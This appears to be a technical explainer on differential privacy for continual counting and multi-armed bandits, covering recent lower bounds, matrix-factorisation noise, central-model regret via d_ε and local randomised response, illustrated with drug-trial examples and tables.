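In 2010 Dwork and colleagues proved that any method with pure privacy has a worst error of at least order (log T)/ε. This was a factor of log T below the error of the best known method, and for sixteen years nobody knew whether a better method existed. In July 2026 Konstantina Bairaktari and Kasper Green Larsen raised the lower bound to (log T)^1.5, which matched the error of the Gaussian tree when δ is a small constant but was still below that of the Laplace tree.

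Two groups then closed the remaining gap for pure privacy at about the same time. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, extended the July method to prove a lower bound of (log T)²/ε. Harrison and Leeman proved the same bound and also covered squared error and every useful size of δ. Upadhyay (2026), in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, credits the proof in Harrison and Leeman's first preprint to OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra. Harrison and Leeman write that they started from the July proof, worked interactively with Astra and several Gemini models, and checked the results themselves.

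Both lower bounds apply to every possible method, even one that sees the whole stream in advance. A doctor who waited until the end of the trial and then released all the running totals at once would need noise of the same order, so the difficulty does not come from publishing early totals before later rewards arrive.

These are the rates that Harrison and Leeman establish, up to constant factors.

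| Privacy | Worst error in any round | Mean squared error | Noise that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, or δ at most 1/T | log²(Tε)/ε | log³(Tε)/ε² | Laplace |
| δ between 1/T and ε/2 | log^1.5(Tε)·√log(ε/δ)/ε | log²(Tε)·log(ε/δ)/ε² | Gaussian |

The tree achieves all of them, but when ε is very small, its smallest block must cover about 1/ε rounds, which is why the table has log(Tε) instead of log T. Worst error matters most for monitoring, as with the flu counts, and squared error matters most for learning.

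When δ is small enough to be safe, the error grows no more slowly under approximate privacy than under pure privacy. With one patient per round, Kasiviswanathan and Smith's threshold for a meaningful guarantee is a δ of about ε²/T, which falls in the first row of the table for any ε up to 1. Approximate privacy can still reduce the error by a constant factor. For a million rounds and a δ of one in a million, Gaussian noise is about a fifth smaller than Laplace noise by the formula above, and Laplace noise is smaller only when δ is below about one in a billion.

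The proofs describe how the error grows, but they don't give a usable minimum error for a real trial. Harrison and Leeman's argument, as written, applies only when Tε is above e^5500, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The bounds also concern the hardest streams. Bairaktari and colleagues note that an older method has an error of order log T + (log m)² when only m of the T rewards are 1, as with a rare side effect.

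### Finding a changed block

Both proofs show that a method cannot be both accurate and private, because accurate totals would let an attacker find where the data had changed. Harrison and Leeman start with a string of random bits and repeat each bit k times to form a stream of constant blocks. They then flip one block chosen at random. The attacker has the flipped stream and the method's noisy totals for the original stream, and must find the flipped block.

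The attacker subtracts the exact totals of the flipped stream from the published totals and divides by k. Before the flipped block, the result is the method's error divided by k. After the block, it is that error shifted by +1 or −1. If the method is accurate, the shift should stand out.

The attacker looks for it by dividing the stream into quarters, each quarter into four smaller quarters, and so on down to single blocks. This makes a tree with about log₄(T/k) levels, and each block lies at the end of one path. At each level the attacker tests every quarter by comparing two of the others:

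| Where the flipped block might be | Quarters to compare | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | second and fourth | none |
| Second quarter | first and third | one step |
| Third quarter | second and fourth | one step |
| Fourth quarter | first and third | none |

A path gains points when the difference is as expected and loses points otherwise. The attacker doesn't know whether the step is up or down, so the attacker tries both and keeps the better score. The comparison always leaves out the quarter under test, because the totals change gradually inside the flipped block and would blur the result.

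The points at each branching add up to zero over the four quarters, so a path chosen at random scores about zero on average. If the method's errors are small, the path to the flipped block gains about half a point at every level. Harrison and Leeman count the block as found if its path averages at least a quarter of a point per level. Errors can prevent this only if they differ substantially between quarters at many levels, and those differences add up to a large overall error.

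Privacy makes finding the block unlikely. If the method had run on the flipped stream instead, its output would contain no information about which block the flip affected, because that stream is also a uniformly random string of bits. The score of the path to that block would be a random walk around zero, and the chance of its reaching the threshold would shrink exponentially with the number of levels. The real and flipped streams differ in k entries, so by group privacy the chance on the real stream is at most e^(kε) times as large. If k is a small enough multiple of (log T)/ε, that chance is still small.

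The attacker therefore usually fails, so the method's errors must be large enough to cause this. They must be of order k at each of about log T levels, which adds up to (log T)²/ε. The 2010 argument also hid a changed block of length proportional to log T, but it used a stream of zeros and established the order-k error only once.

Bairaktari and colleagues use a different attacker, who walks down a binary tree and, with probability 3/4 at each node, takes the branch that the noisy totals favour. Compared with guessing blindly, the attacker is 1.5 times as likely to take the right branch when the totals favour it, and half as likely when they favour the wrong one. If the totals are right most of the time, the attacker's advantage over blind guessing is exponential in the height of the tree. Group privacy rules out such an advantage unless the noise is large.

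### From totals to learning

Bandit rules can use the tree directly. DP-UCB, for example, keeps one tree per arm, and by parallel composition the total privacy loss is no greater than that of a single tree.

Other learners choose from a continuous range of options, such as the weights of a model that predicts which adverts a user will like. To show what can go wrong, Jain and colleagues describe a search engine that starts promoting an advert to people who have searched for a certain disease. When someone clicks on it, the advertiser can guess what that person searched for.

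In the setting they study, the learner picks a set of weights w in each round and then sees how costly every possible choice would have been. The follow-the-leader rule picks the weights with the lowest total cost so far. If the model predicts an outcome y from a participant's characteristics x as w·x, and the cost is the squared error, the total cost after t rounds is

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² = wᵀ(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)w − 2w·(Σyᵢxᵢ) + Σyᵢ².

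The last term doesn't depend on w, so the best weights depend on the data only through the running totals Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and Σyᵢxᵢ. Jain and colleagues extended Dwork and colleagues' technique to this case and got regret of order (log T)^1.5. Their method for more general loss functions adds noise to every output, and its regret grows roughly as √T.

A neural network's cost doesn't reduce to a few fixed totals like these, but gradients provide a substitute. The gradient g_t is a list of numbers that describes how the cost in round t would change if each weight increased slightly. Write G_t = g₁ + … + g_t for the running total of gradients. The follow-the-regularised-leader rule picks the w that minimises

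G_t·w + (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the starting point and λ controls how far the weights can move. The solution is w = w₀ − G_t/λ, so the weights are a starting point minus a scaled running total.

DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021, releases the running total of gradients with noise from a binary tree. It first shrinks any gradient above a set length, which limits how much one record can change the total. A changed record also affects later gradients, because the learner computes them at different weights. The privacy proof holds the published weights fixed, as proofs for private bandits hold earlier choices fixed, so the changed record alters only its own gradient. Protecting a record that the learner uses several times requires more noise.

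DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately, adds independent noise to each gradient. This is the "noise on every reward" method applied to gradients, so the noise in the weights grows with the square root of the number of steps. DP-SGD compensates by choosing the records for each step at random and keeping the choice secret, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. DP-FTRL doesn't rely on random selection, so it suits services that have to learn from people's phones whenever those phones are online.

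### Noise that cancels earlier noise

The tree is one example of a more general method called matrix factorisation. Let x be the list of rewards and A the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that Ax is the list of running totals. Write A as a product BC. The doctor computes Cx, adds independent Gaussian noise z, and multiplies by B:

B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz.

The published totals equal the true totals plus the noise Bz. One reward can change Cx by at most the length of C's longest column, so that length determines how large z has to be. The rows of B determine how much of z ends up in each total. Setting B = A and C to the identity matrix adds noise to every reward, while setting B to the identity and C = A adds fresh noise to every total. In the tree method, C is the matrix that computes the block sums.

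Another choice is to set both B and C to the square root of A. This is equivalent to adding noise z_t − z_{t−1}/2 − z_{t−2}/8 − z_{t−3}/16 and so on to the reward in round t, so each round's noise partly cancels the noise of earlier rounds. The next table gives each method's noise in the worst round as a multiple of the Gaussian noise that the doctor would need to release just one total.

| Method | 8 rounds | 1,048,576 rounds |
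|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reward | 2.8 | 1,024 |
| Fresh noise on every total | 2.8 | 1,024 |
| Binary tree | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| Square root of A | 1.7 | 5.5 |

Unlike the tree, the square-root method beats the simple methods even over eight rounds. Over a million rounds, its noise is 3.7 times smaller than the tree's. This ratio rises toward a limit of about 4.5 as T grows, because both methods' noise grows in proportion to log T.

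The 2026 lower bounds rule out a better growth rate. Harrison and Leeman report that Awnon Bhowmik and Mahmudul Hasan had already shown, for pure privacy, that correlated Laplace noise cannot bring the mean squared error below the order of (log T)³. Harrison and Leeman extend this limit to every method. Constant factors can still matter a good deal in training, because the noise is added directly to the model's weights. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that DP-FTRL with correlated noise outperforms DP-SGD.

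## The cost when the data collector is trusted

A doctor who only has to choose between treatments doesn't need a private running total, which requires noise that grows with the length of the trial. In the central model, where the doctor sees the true outcomes and only the assignments become public, privacy adds much less regret than the binary tree mechanism would suggest, and in some trials it adds almost none. For outcomes of 0 or 1, researchers now know the added regret almost exactly, because Azize and colleagues proved a lower bound on the regret of every private method and gave two methods whose regret can come arbitrarily close to that bound in long trials.

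### How many patients the worse treatment must get

Even without privacy, a doctor has to keep giving some patients the treatment that looks worse. Suppose A has cured 60% of its patients so far and B has cured 50%. If the doctor stops giving B after n patients have received it, there is some chance that B is the better drug and those n patients were unlucky, in which case nearly every later patient gets the worse drug. To keep regret low over T patients, the doctor has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T.

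How fast that chance falls depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two cure rates p and q is

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

When n patients recover at rate p, their outcomes are typically e^(n·kl(p, q)) times as likely under p as under q. The doctor can therefore drop B once n·kl(0.5, 0.6) reaches ln T. With T = 10,000 patients, ln T is 9.21 and kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, so B needs about 451 patients. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that works for all cure rates can use fewer, to leading order.

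The dependence on ln T comes from seeing only one outcome per patient. *Optimal Gap-Dependent Regret for Private Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning* (Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) studies a learner who sees every arm's reward in each round. In that setting, neither the ordinary regret nor the regret added by privacy, which is of order (log K)/ε, grows with T.

For bandits, Azize and colleagues replace the divergence with a smaller quantity, d_ε. Their bound covers every ε-differentially private policy that is consistent, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the cure rates are. (A doctor who gives everyone A is not consistent, because the regret is enormous if B is better.) For such a policy, in the limit of large T,

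Regret(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δₐ / d_ε(μₐ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the worse arms and

d_ε(x, y) = the minimum of ε·|z − x| + kl(z, y) over all z between x and y.

The algorithm must assign about ln T / d_ε(μₐ, μ*) patients to each worse arm. In the example with ε = 0.1, d_ε is 0.0088, so B needs about 1,050 patients, compared with 451 without privacy.

### Bad luck and changed outcomes

The two terms in d_ε correspond to two ways a doctor could mistake a good drug for a bad one. The doctor has seen drug B cure 50% of the patients who took it and has to rule out that its true cure rate is slightly above 60%. One possibility is that the low observed rate was bad luck, which the divergence measures.

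Part of the cost comes from group privacy, because changing k outcomes changes the probability of any list of assignments by a factor of at most e^(kε). Changing about one outcome in ten turns a 60% cure rate into a 50% one. A doctor whose assignments must protect privacy can react only weakly to those changes, and so may be nearly as likely to drop a good drug as a bad one.

Combining bad luck with changed outcomes gives a smaller total penalty than either alone. A little bad luck is common, since a drug that cures 60% of patients will often cure only 58% of a sample, but each further step down is less likely to happen by chance. At a sample rate of z, the penalty for a further step by luck is the log-odds of 60% minus the log-odds of z, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1−p)). The penalty for a changed outcome is always ε. The total is smallest when luck accounts for the steps until its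 penalty reaches ε and changed outcomes account for the rest.

At ε = 0.1 the switch comes at z = 57.6%. For the 1,050 or so patients in the example, about 79 changed outcomes contribute a factor of about 2,800, and luck contributes a factor of about 3.6. Their product is 10,000, which is the number of patients in the trial. When the mixture includes any changed outcomes, the formula simplifies to

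d_ε(μₐ, μ*) = ε·(1 − μₐ) − ln(μ* + (1 − μ*)·e^ε).

### The proof

The proof compares three imaginary trials. Drug A cures 60% of patients in all of them. Drug B cures 50% in the first trial, which stands for the real one, 57.6% in the second and slightly more than 60% in the third. Azize and colleagues show that if the doctor often gave B to too few patients in the first trial, the doctor would also do so too often in the third, where B is the better drug.

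They link the first trial to the second by coupling the outcomes. For each patient on B, they draw a random number between 0 and 1. The patient recovers in the first trial if the number is below 0.5 and in the second if it is below 0.576. The two outcomes differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.576, which happens 7.6% of the time, and no other coupling makes them agree more often. Patients on A have the same outcome in both trials. The doctor sees only the outcomes from the first trial.

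If B gets at most n patients, the two lists of outcomes differ in about 0.076n places, and almost never in many more when n is large. By group privacy, moving from the first list to the second changes the probability of the doctor's assignments by a factor of at most about e^(0.076nε).

The step from the second trial to the third uses the classical argument of Lai and Robbins. The outcomes of n patients on B are about e^(n·kl(0.576, 0.6)) times as likely in the second trial as in the third, and again almost never much more likely than that. So any event in which at most n patients receive B is at most about that many times as probable in the second trial as in the third.

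In the third trial, a consistent doctor gives A very few patients, on average fewer than T^0.01, say, once T is large enough. If B gets at most n patients, then A gets at least T − n, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most T^0.01/(T − n). Putting the steps together for the real trial,

Pr[B gets at most n patients] ≤ e^(n·(0.076ε + kl(0.576, 0.6))) · T^0.01/(T − n),

apart from small corrections for the rare cases that the argument sets aside. If n is slightly below ln T divided by the bracket in the exponent, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, so B almost always gets more than n patients. The argument works for any intermediate cure rate z, and the z that makes the bracket smallest gives the strongest bound, which is the one with d_ε.

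For rewards of 0 or 1, the bound in *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* has min(kl, 6ε·gap) in place of d_ε. It accounts for luck alone or changed outcomes alone, but not a combination of the two, and it weights each changed outcome by 6ε instead of ε. In the example at ε = 0.1, that minimum is the ordinary divergence, so privacy does not change the older bound, but it more than doubles the number of patients on B in the newer one.

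### When privacy is free

If ε is large enough, changed outcomes are never worth their price, and d_ε equals the ordinary divergence. This happens when

ε ≥ ln(μ*/(1 − μ*)) − ln(μₐ/(1 − μₐ)),

the difference between the two arms' log-odds. For cure rates of 60% and 50% the threshold is 0.41. For 80% and 60%, the rates in the first trial of this report, it is 0.98.

The next table gives ln T / d_ε, the leading term in the number of patients given the worse drug, for a trial of 10,000 patients.

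| ε | 60% against 50% | 80% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | 451 | 88 |
| 1 | 451 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 118 |
| 0.3 | 484 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 1,047 | 480 |
| 0.05 | 1,960 | 940 |
| 0.01 | 9,322 | 4,624 |

Privacy protection more often adds no regret when the drugs are hard to tell apart. Such a trial needs many patients on each drug anyway, and the privacy noise shrinks relative to chance variation as patients accumulate. Without privacy, the trial with the easier comparison could have dropped the worse drug after 88 patients, but at ε = 0.1 it needs more than five times as many. Under strong protection, d_ε is close to ε times the gap, so each worse arm adds about (ln T)/ε to the regret whatever its gap. At ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is about 92 lost cures per worse arm.

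These counts are asymptotic and can be far from what a real trial requires, as the last row of the table shows. Assigning every patient by coin toss reveals nothing about anyone's outcome and puts only about 5,000 of the 10,000 patients on the worse drug, so a trial of this length can't require 9,322. The bound describes how regret grows over very long trials, and at any given T the terms that grow more slowly than ln T can be large, whether positive or negative.

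Pooling outcomes still clearly reduces the loss. The softened repeat-or-switch rule, which randomises after each outcome, loses nearly 900 cures per 10,000 patients at ε = 1 when the cure rates are 80% and 60%, while the leading term in the table corresponds to a loss of about 18.

The bound extends to rewards with values other than 0 and 1, where the total variation distance replaces |z − x|. This distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outcomes differ.

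*When Privacy Meets Partial Information* also considers the least favourable cure rates for a fixed T, where the regret of any private method is at least

max{ √(T(K−1))/27, (K−1)/(131ε) }.

The first term applies without privacy too, so privacy raises this lower bound only when the second term is larger. With 100 arms and a million rounds, the first term is 369, and the second exceeds it only if ε is below about 0.002. The paper gives a threshold of 0.05 because it inverts the ratio of the two constants. The paper's own methods come fairly close to the lower bound, with a worst-case regret of order √(KT·log T) + (K·log T)/ε. If the hidden constants are similar, the privacy term is the smaller one whenever ε is above about 0.04, for the same K and T.

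This fits the thresholds above, because the worst-case problems have tiny gaps of around √(K/T) between arms. With cure rates of 51% and 50%, privacy adds no regret when ε is at least 0.04. Privacy may increase regret by a much larger proportion when a hospital compares a very good drug with a very bad one, but the regret without privacy is small in that case.

### From running totals to separate phases

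Nikita Mishra and Abhradeep Thakurta published DP-UCB in 2015. It was the first private bandit method with regret polylogarithmic in T. Its UCB margin has to cover the noise from each arm's binary tree, which is of order (log T)^2.5/ε in the standard analysis. Privacy therefore adds regret of order K·(log T)^2.5/ε, while the lower bound known since 2018 is only of order K·(log T)/ε. At ten million rounds, the two differ by a factor of about 65, ignoring constants.

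*An Optimal Private Stochastic-MAB Algorithm Based on an Optimal Private Stopping Rule* (Sajed and Sheffet, 2019) identified the tree as the source of the problem. The 2015 paper *Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits* had claimed a smaller added regret, but Sajed and Sheffet object that it relies on approximate privacy and omits factors of order log T. A more accurate running total would not have solved the problem, because the 2026 lower bounds for counting show that the typical error of any such total is at least of order (log T)^1.5/ε, which is still too large.

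A bandit algorithm avoids this penalty because it doesn't need a total after every patient. It can update its estimate of a drug only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on patients have taken it. The delay at most roughly doubles the number of patients given a bad drug. Over a million patients, each drug then needs about 20 noisy sums instead of a million.

If each sum covers only the patients since the previous sum, as in DP-TS-UCB, adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each one is enough to keep all the sums private. The attack behind the counting lower bounds relies on comparing totals, so it can't be used within a batch, where no totals are released.

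Sajed and Sheffet's algorithm, DP-SE, is a private version of successive elimination. It works in phases, and phase e aims to remove every arm whose gap is at least 2^(−e):

1. Give every remaining arm the same number of patients, which grows as 4^e for chance variation and as 2^e/ε for the noise, whichever is larger.
2. Compute each arm's average from this phase only, and add Laplace noise.
3. Remove every arm whose noisy average trails the highest one by more than a set margin.
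4. Discard all the averages and start the next phase.

Each phase is at least twice as long as the last, so throwing away earlier outcomes increases regret by only a constant factor. The regret is of order Σ(log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)/ε, which matches both known lower bounds up to constants.

Without privacy, successive elimination and UCB perform equally well, up to constant factors. But UCB makes a data-dependent choice in every round, while successive elimination does so only when it removes an arm, at most K − 1 times. Sajed and Sheffet suggest that making the simpler algorithm private adds less regret.

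They concede that the improvement is only in logarithmic factors, and that the ordinary regret hides it in many natural settings. In simulations, however, DP-SE's regret was at most a fifth of DP-UCB's in every setting they tried. The settings covered four patterns of success rates, 3 to 20 arms and ε from 0.1 to 1, each over 50 million rounds.

DP-SE still uses far more patients than it should. In the DP-SE paper's test with one arm at 75%, four at 70% and ε = 0.25, the algorithm's formulas give each weak arm about 62,800 patients before removing it: 2,700 in the first phase, 11,700 in the second and 48,400 in the third. The lower bound's leading term is about 2,800 per weak arm. The rule for chance variation sets the number of patients in all three phases, so a somewhat larger or smaller ε would not change these numbers. This is consistent with a later finding that DP-SE's regret stays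 roughly flat as ε varies. DP-SE also needs to know T in advance.

Hu, Huang and Mehta (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Private Online Learning in a Stochastic Environment*, removed the need to know T by adapting UCB to the same idea. Their method stores each arm's rewards in arrays of 2, 4, 8 and more, and releases a noisy average when an array fills up. The index for an arm whose latest full array holds n rewards is

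noisy average + √(3·ln t / n) + 3·ln t / (εn),

with one margin for chance and another for the noise. They describe the method as lazy, because it rarely updates its averages, and forgetful, because it ignores all but the latest full array. It performed about as well as DP-SE in their simulations.

*When Privacy Meets Partial Information* generalized this to any method that ranks arms by an optimistic index. Each time the doctor selects an arm, the doctor assigns it to as many new patients as have received it so far, then judges it only on the new patients' outcomes. The best of the resulting methods is AdaP-KLUCB, whose index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a fixed margin.

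This matters most for cure rates near 0 or 1, where chance variation is small. For rates of 90% and 99%, the divergence is about nine times 2·gap², the figure used in a standard margin. In a test with five arms, ε = 1 and ten million rounds, AdaP-KLUCB had the lowest regret of the four methods, about a tenth that of DP-SE and DP-UCB. Its regret bound has the same form as the 2022 lower bound, but Azize and colleagues point out that its constants can depend on the cure rates.

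| Algorithm | Data behind each noisy average | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| DP-UCB | all rewards, through a tree | Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)^2.5/ε |
| DP-SE | current phase only | Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)/ε |
| AdaP-KLUCB | latest episode only | Σ C₁·Δₐ·(log T) / min(kl, C₂·ε·Δₐ) |
| DP-KLUCB, DP-IMED | all rewards, in batches | α·Σ Δₐ·(ln T)/d_ε, with α close to 1 |

The first two bounds hold up to constant factors. The sums run over the worse arms, and kl stands for kl(μₐ, μ*).

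### Keeping the old rewards

All the methods that matched the lower bound up to constants threw away old rewards, so researchers began to suspect that this was necessary. Hu and colleagues conjectured that an algorithm that is neither lazy nor forgetful cannot be optimal. They could prove only that a version of UCB that uses every reward in every round comes within a factor of about log log T of the best growth rate. In their simulations, this version did badly at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 and well at ε = 8 and above.

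Azize and colleagues found that an algorithm can keep all its rewards. DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED also assign patients to each arm in growing batches and add one Laplace draw to each batch's sum. They then add each noisy sum to the arm's running total and use that total. Each reward still enters only one noisy sum, and by the post-processing property, adding noisy sums together does not weaken privacy. However, a total over m batches contains m noise draws instead of one.

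When batches double in size, the average of all batches eventually has a smaller error than the average of the last batch at any ε, because the number of noise draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients. Suppose an arm that cures about half its patients has treated 1,023 people in ten batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. At ε = 1, the average of the last batch has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, including the noise, and the average of all ten batches has a standard error of 1.6 points. At ε = 0.1, the ten noise draws make the full average worse, with a standard error of 4.6 points against 3.5 for the last batch. After 20 batches and about a million patients, the full average is better even at ε = 0.1, with a standard error of 0.049 points against 0.069.

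The proof that this is enough rests on a new bound for noisy averages. Earlier analyses handled chance and noise separately and gave each its own margin, as in the index above. Azize and colleagues bound the two together. If an arm's true cure rate is μ, the probability that its noisy average over n patients is as far off as x is roughly

e^(−n·d_ε(x, μ)),

as long as there are few batches compared with patients. The reason is the same trade-off as in the lower bound. Chance moves the average from μ to some z, and the noise has to make up the remaining n·|z − x| cures. Large values of Laplace noise become rarer by a factor of e^ε for every extra unit, so a unit of noise costs exactly as much as a changed outcome. The cheapest mixture is therefore the same in both calculations, and this is why the upper and lower bounds meet.

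Both algorithms use d_ε to choose arms. For each arm, DP-KLUCB finds the highest cure rate μ for which d_ε(noisy average, μ) is at most (ln t)/n, and it picks the arm with the highest such rate. DP-IMED computes

n·d_ε(noisy average, highest noisy average) + ln n

for each arm and picks the smallest. The first term is zero for the arm that currently leads, so its index is just the logarithm of its number of patients. A trailing arm gets another batch only when n·d_ε is still smaller than about ln T, which is the lower bound's requirement turned into a rule.

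If the best arm's success rate is below 100%, the regret of both algorithms is at most α·Σ Δₐ·(ln T)/d_ε(μₐ, μ*), plus terms that grow more slowly than ln T. Successive batches grow by a factor of α, which the doctor can set arbitrarily close to 1. Batch sizes that grow as a power of the batch number would remove this factor from the bound. The proof covers only rewards of 0 or 1, and Azize and colleagues leave other distributions to future work.

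They present this as a refutation of the conjecture that forgetting is necessary, and it does refute that claim. But the original conjecture was about algorithms that avoid both forgetting and laziness, and DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED are still lazy because they update an arm only at the end of a batch. An optimal algorithm that uses every reward and updates after every patient would refute the original conjecture.

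Later papers also use d_ε, the mixture of luck and changed outcomes, to study trials that aim only to find the best arm. Jourdan and Azize apply it to trials that run until the doctor is confident of the answer, and their upper and lower bounds on the number of patients differ by a factor of less than 8. *Asymptotically Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed-Budget under Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to trials with a fixed number of patients.

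### Testing the new algorithms

Azize and colleagues compared their two algorithms with DP-SE, AdaP-KLUCB and Lazy-DP-TS, a private form of Thompson sampling that also works in batches. They ran each algorithm 20 times, with five arms and a million rounds per run. Their main comparison used ε = 0.25 and two sets of success rates. The lower bound's leading term shows that privacy affects the two sets differently.

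| Success rates | Regret bound without privacy | Regret bound at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, and four arms at 70% | 432 | 432 |
| 75%, 62.5%, 50%, 37.5% and 25% | 98 | 247 |

In the first problem, ε = 0.25 is almost exactly the threshold at which privacy stops raising the bound. The second problem is easier without privacy, and adding privacy multiplies its bound by 2.5.

DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED had lower regret than the other private algorithms on both problems, on two further sets of success rates, and for values of ε from 0.01 to 1. In the best cases, their average regret was a tenth of the other private algorithms'. Azize and colleagues say the new algorithms did better because they do not discard half of their samples and because their index allows for an error of (ln t)/n, about a third of what AdaP-KLUCB and Lazy-DP-TS need. For a fair comparison, the researchers ran both new algorithms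 with batches that double in size, so the theory guaranteed only regret of at most twice the lower bound.

A last simulation tested how the lower bound changes with ε. It ran DP-IMED for ten million rounds, with batches growing by 10% at a time, on one arm with a success rate of 80% and four with 10%. DP-IMED's regret matched the lower bound across a hundred values of ε between 0 and 1. For these success rates, the 2022 bound had implied that privacy added no regret above ε = 0.27. A simulation of AdaP-KLUCB had seemed to support this, since its regret stopped depending on ε at about 0.3. Under the newer bound, the threshold is 3.58, and at ε = 1 the bound is still nearly twice as high as it would be without privacy.

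## The cost when the data collector is not trusted

In the central model, the doctor holds every patient's true outcome and could misuse, leak or lose it. In the local model, each patient's own device randomises the outcome before sending it, so the doctor never receives the true outcome and chooses treatments from the randomised reports alone. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a shopping site whose records show who buys heart medicine. Noise that the site adds later does not help customers who want to hide an illness from the site itself.

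A randomised function M is ε-locally private if, for any two rewards r and r′ and every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r′) ∈ S].

A bandit algorithm is ε-locally private if each choice depends only on earlier choices, earlier reports and fresh randomness. By the post-processing property, the list of assignments has the same guarantee, so a locally private trial is also private in the central sense, although the doctor still knows which drug each patient took.

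### Randomised response shrinks the gap

For outcomes of 0 or 1, the standard mechanism is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. The patient reports the true outcome with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, about 27% of reports are false.

The Bernoulli mechanism of Ren and colleagues extends this to any reward r between 0 and 1. The device sends a 1 with probability

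(r·e^ε + 1 − r)/(1 + e^ε)

and a 0 otherwise. This probability rises from 1/(1+e^ε) at r = 0 to e^ε/(1+e^ε) at r = 1, so two rewards can never make the same report more than e^ε times as likely. If an arm has mean reward μ, its reports have mean

1/2 + s·(μ − 1/2), where s = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Every mean moves towards one half, and every gap between means is multiplied by s. At ε = 1, s is 0.46, so cure rates of 60% and 50% become report rates of 54.6% and 50%. At ε = 0.1, the report rates are 50.5% and 50%.

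The number of patients needed to tell two arms apart grows as one over the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of 1/s². The patients on the worse drug still lose the full original gap, because the randomisation changes their reports and not their health. Regret is therefore multiplied by about

((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))²,

which is 4.7 at ε = 1 and 401 at ε = 0.1. For small ε it is close to 4/ε².

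Pooling still helps when the reports are randomised. The softened repeat-or-switch rule is a local method, since the doctor would get the same assignments by applying plain repeat-or-switch to randomised reports. With cure rates of 80% and 60% and ε = 1, the softened rule loses about 900 cures per 10,000 patients, while a learner that pools the randomised reports loses about 100, by the leading term of its regret.

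### The example with 10,000 patients

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, worked out exactly how many patients a learner needs when it sees only randomised rewards. Write g(μ) for the mean report from an arm with mean reward μ. They prove that any consistent algorithm must give a worse arm a at least about

ln T / kl(g(μₐ), g(μ*))

patients, and they provide two algorithms that match this bound to leading order. It is the Lai–Robbins bound with report rates in place of cure rates.

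The next table applies it to cure rates of 60% and 50% with T = 10,000. Without privacy, the worse drug needs 451 patients.

| ε | Central model | Local model, randomised response | Local model, least for any mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 451 | 464 | 464 |
| 3 | 451 | 553 | 551 |
| 1 | 451 | 2,150 | 2,110 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 7,670 | 7,520 |
| 0.1 | 1,047 | 184,500 | 180,800 |

Under the local model at ε = 0.1, the trial would need 18 times as many patients as it has. Without them, the doctor would learn very little. Suppose 5,000 patients take each drug. After correcting for the randomisation, the estimated difference between the cure rates has a standard error of 20 percentage points, twice the true difference of 10. The doctor would pick the better drug about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

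### No local mechanism does much better

The last column of the table comes from a limit on how much information a randomised report can carry. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) cites a theorem of Asoodeh and Zhang that if two outcome distributions have Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the reports from any ε-locally private mechanism have divergence at most s²·D. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that s² is the smallest factor for which this bound always holds.

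To drop a drug safely, the doctor needs evidence totalling ln T. Each patient's outcome provides at most kl(μₐ, μ*), and the report preserves at most a share s² of that. The doctor must therefore give the worse drug to at least ln T/(s²·kl(μₐ, μ*)) patients. This lower bound holds even if the doctor chooses a different mechanism for each patient based on earlier reports, because the divergences add up over the rounds. In the example, randomised response comes within about 2% of this minimum.

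Ren and colleagues proved an earlier lower bound for all local mechanisms, in which regret is at least

(ln T)/(e^ε − e^(−ε))² · Σ 1/Δₐ

for large T. It has the right growth for small ε, roughly 1/(4ε²), but its constant is loose. For the example at ε = 0.1 it requires 22,900 patients on the worse drug, an eighth of the true figure, and at ε = 1 it requires only 167, fewer than a trial without privacy needs. Allowing a small δ does not remove the 1/ε² either, according to Tenenbaum, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits in the Shuffle Model*, as long as each user sends data only once.

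In the central model, privacy causes no loss to leading order in this example once ε reaches 0.41. The local model has no such threshold, because s is below 1 for every finite ε. A trusted doctor adds one draw of noise to the total for a batch, while in the local model every patient adds noise. This noise never becomes small relative to chance variation, just as when noise is added to every reward in a running total. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated cure rate for a drug that cures 60% of patients, at ε = 0.1.

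| Patients | Chance alone | Central, one noisy total | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 3.16 |

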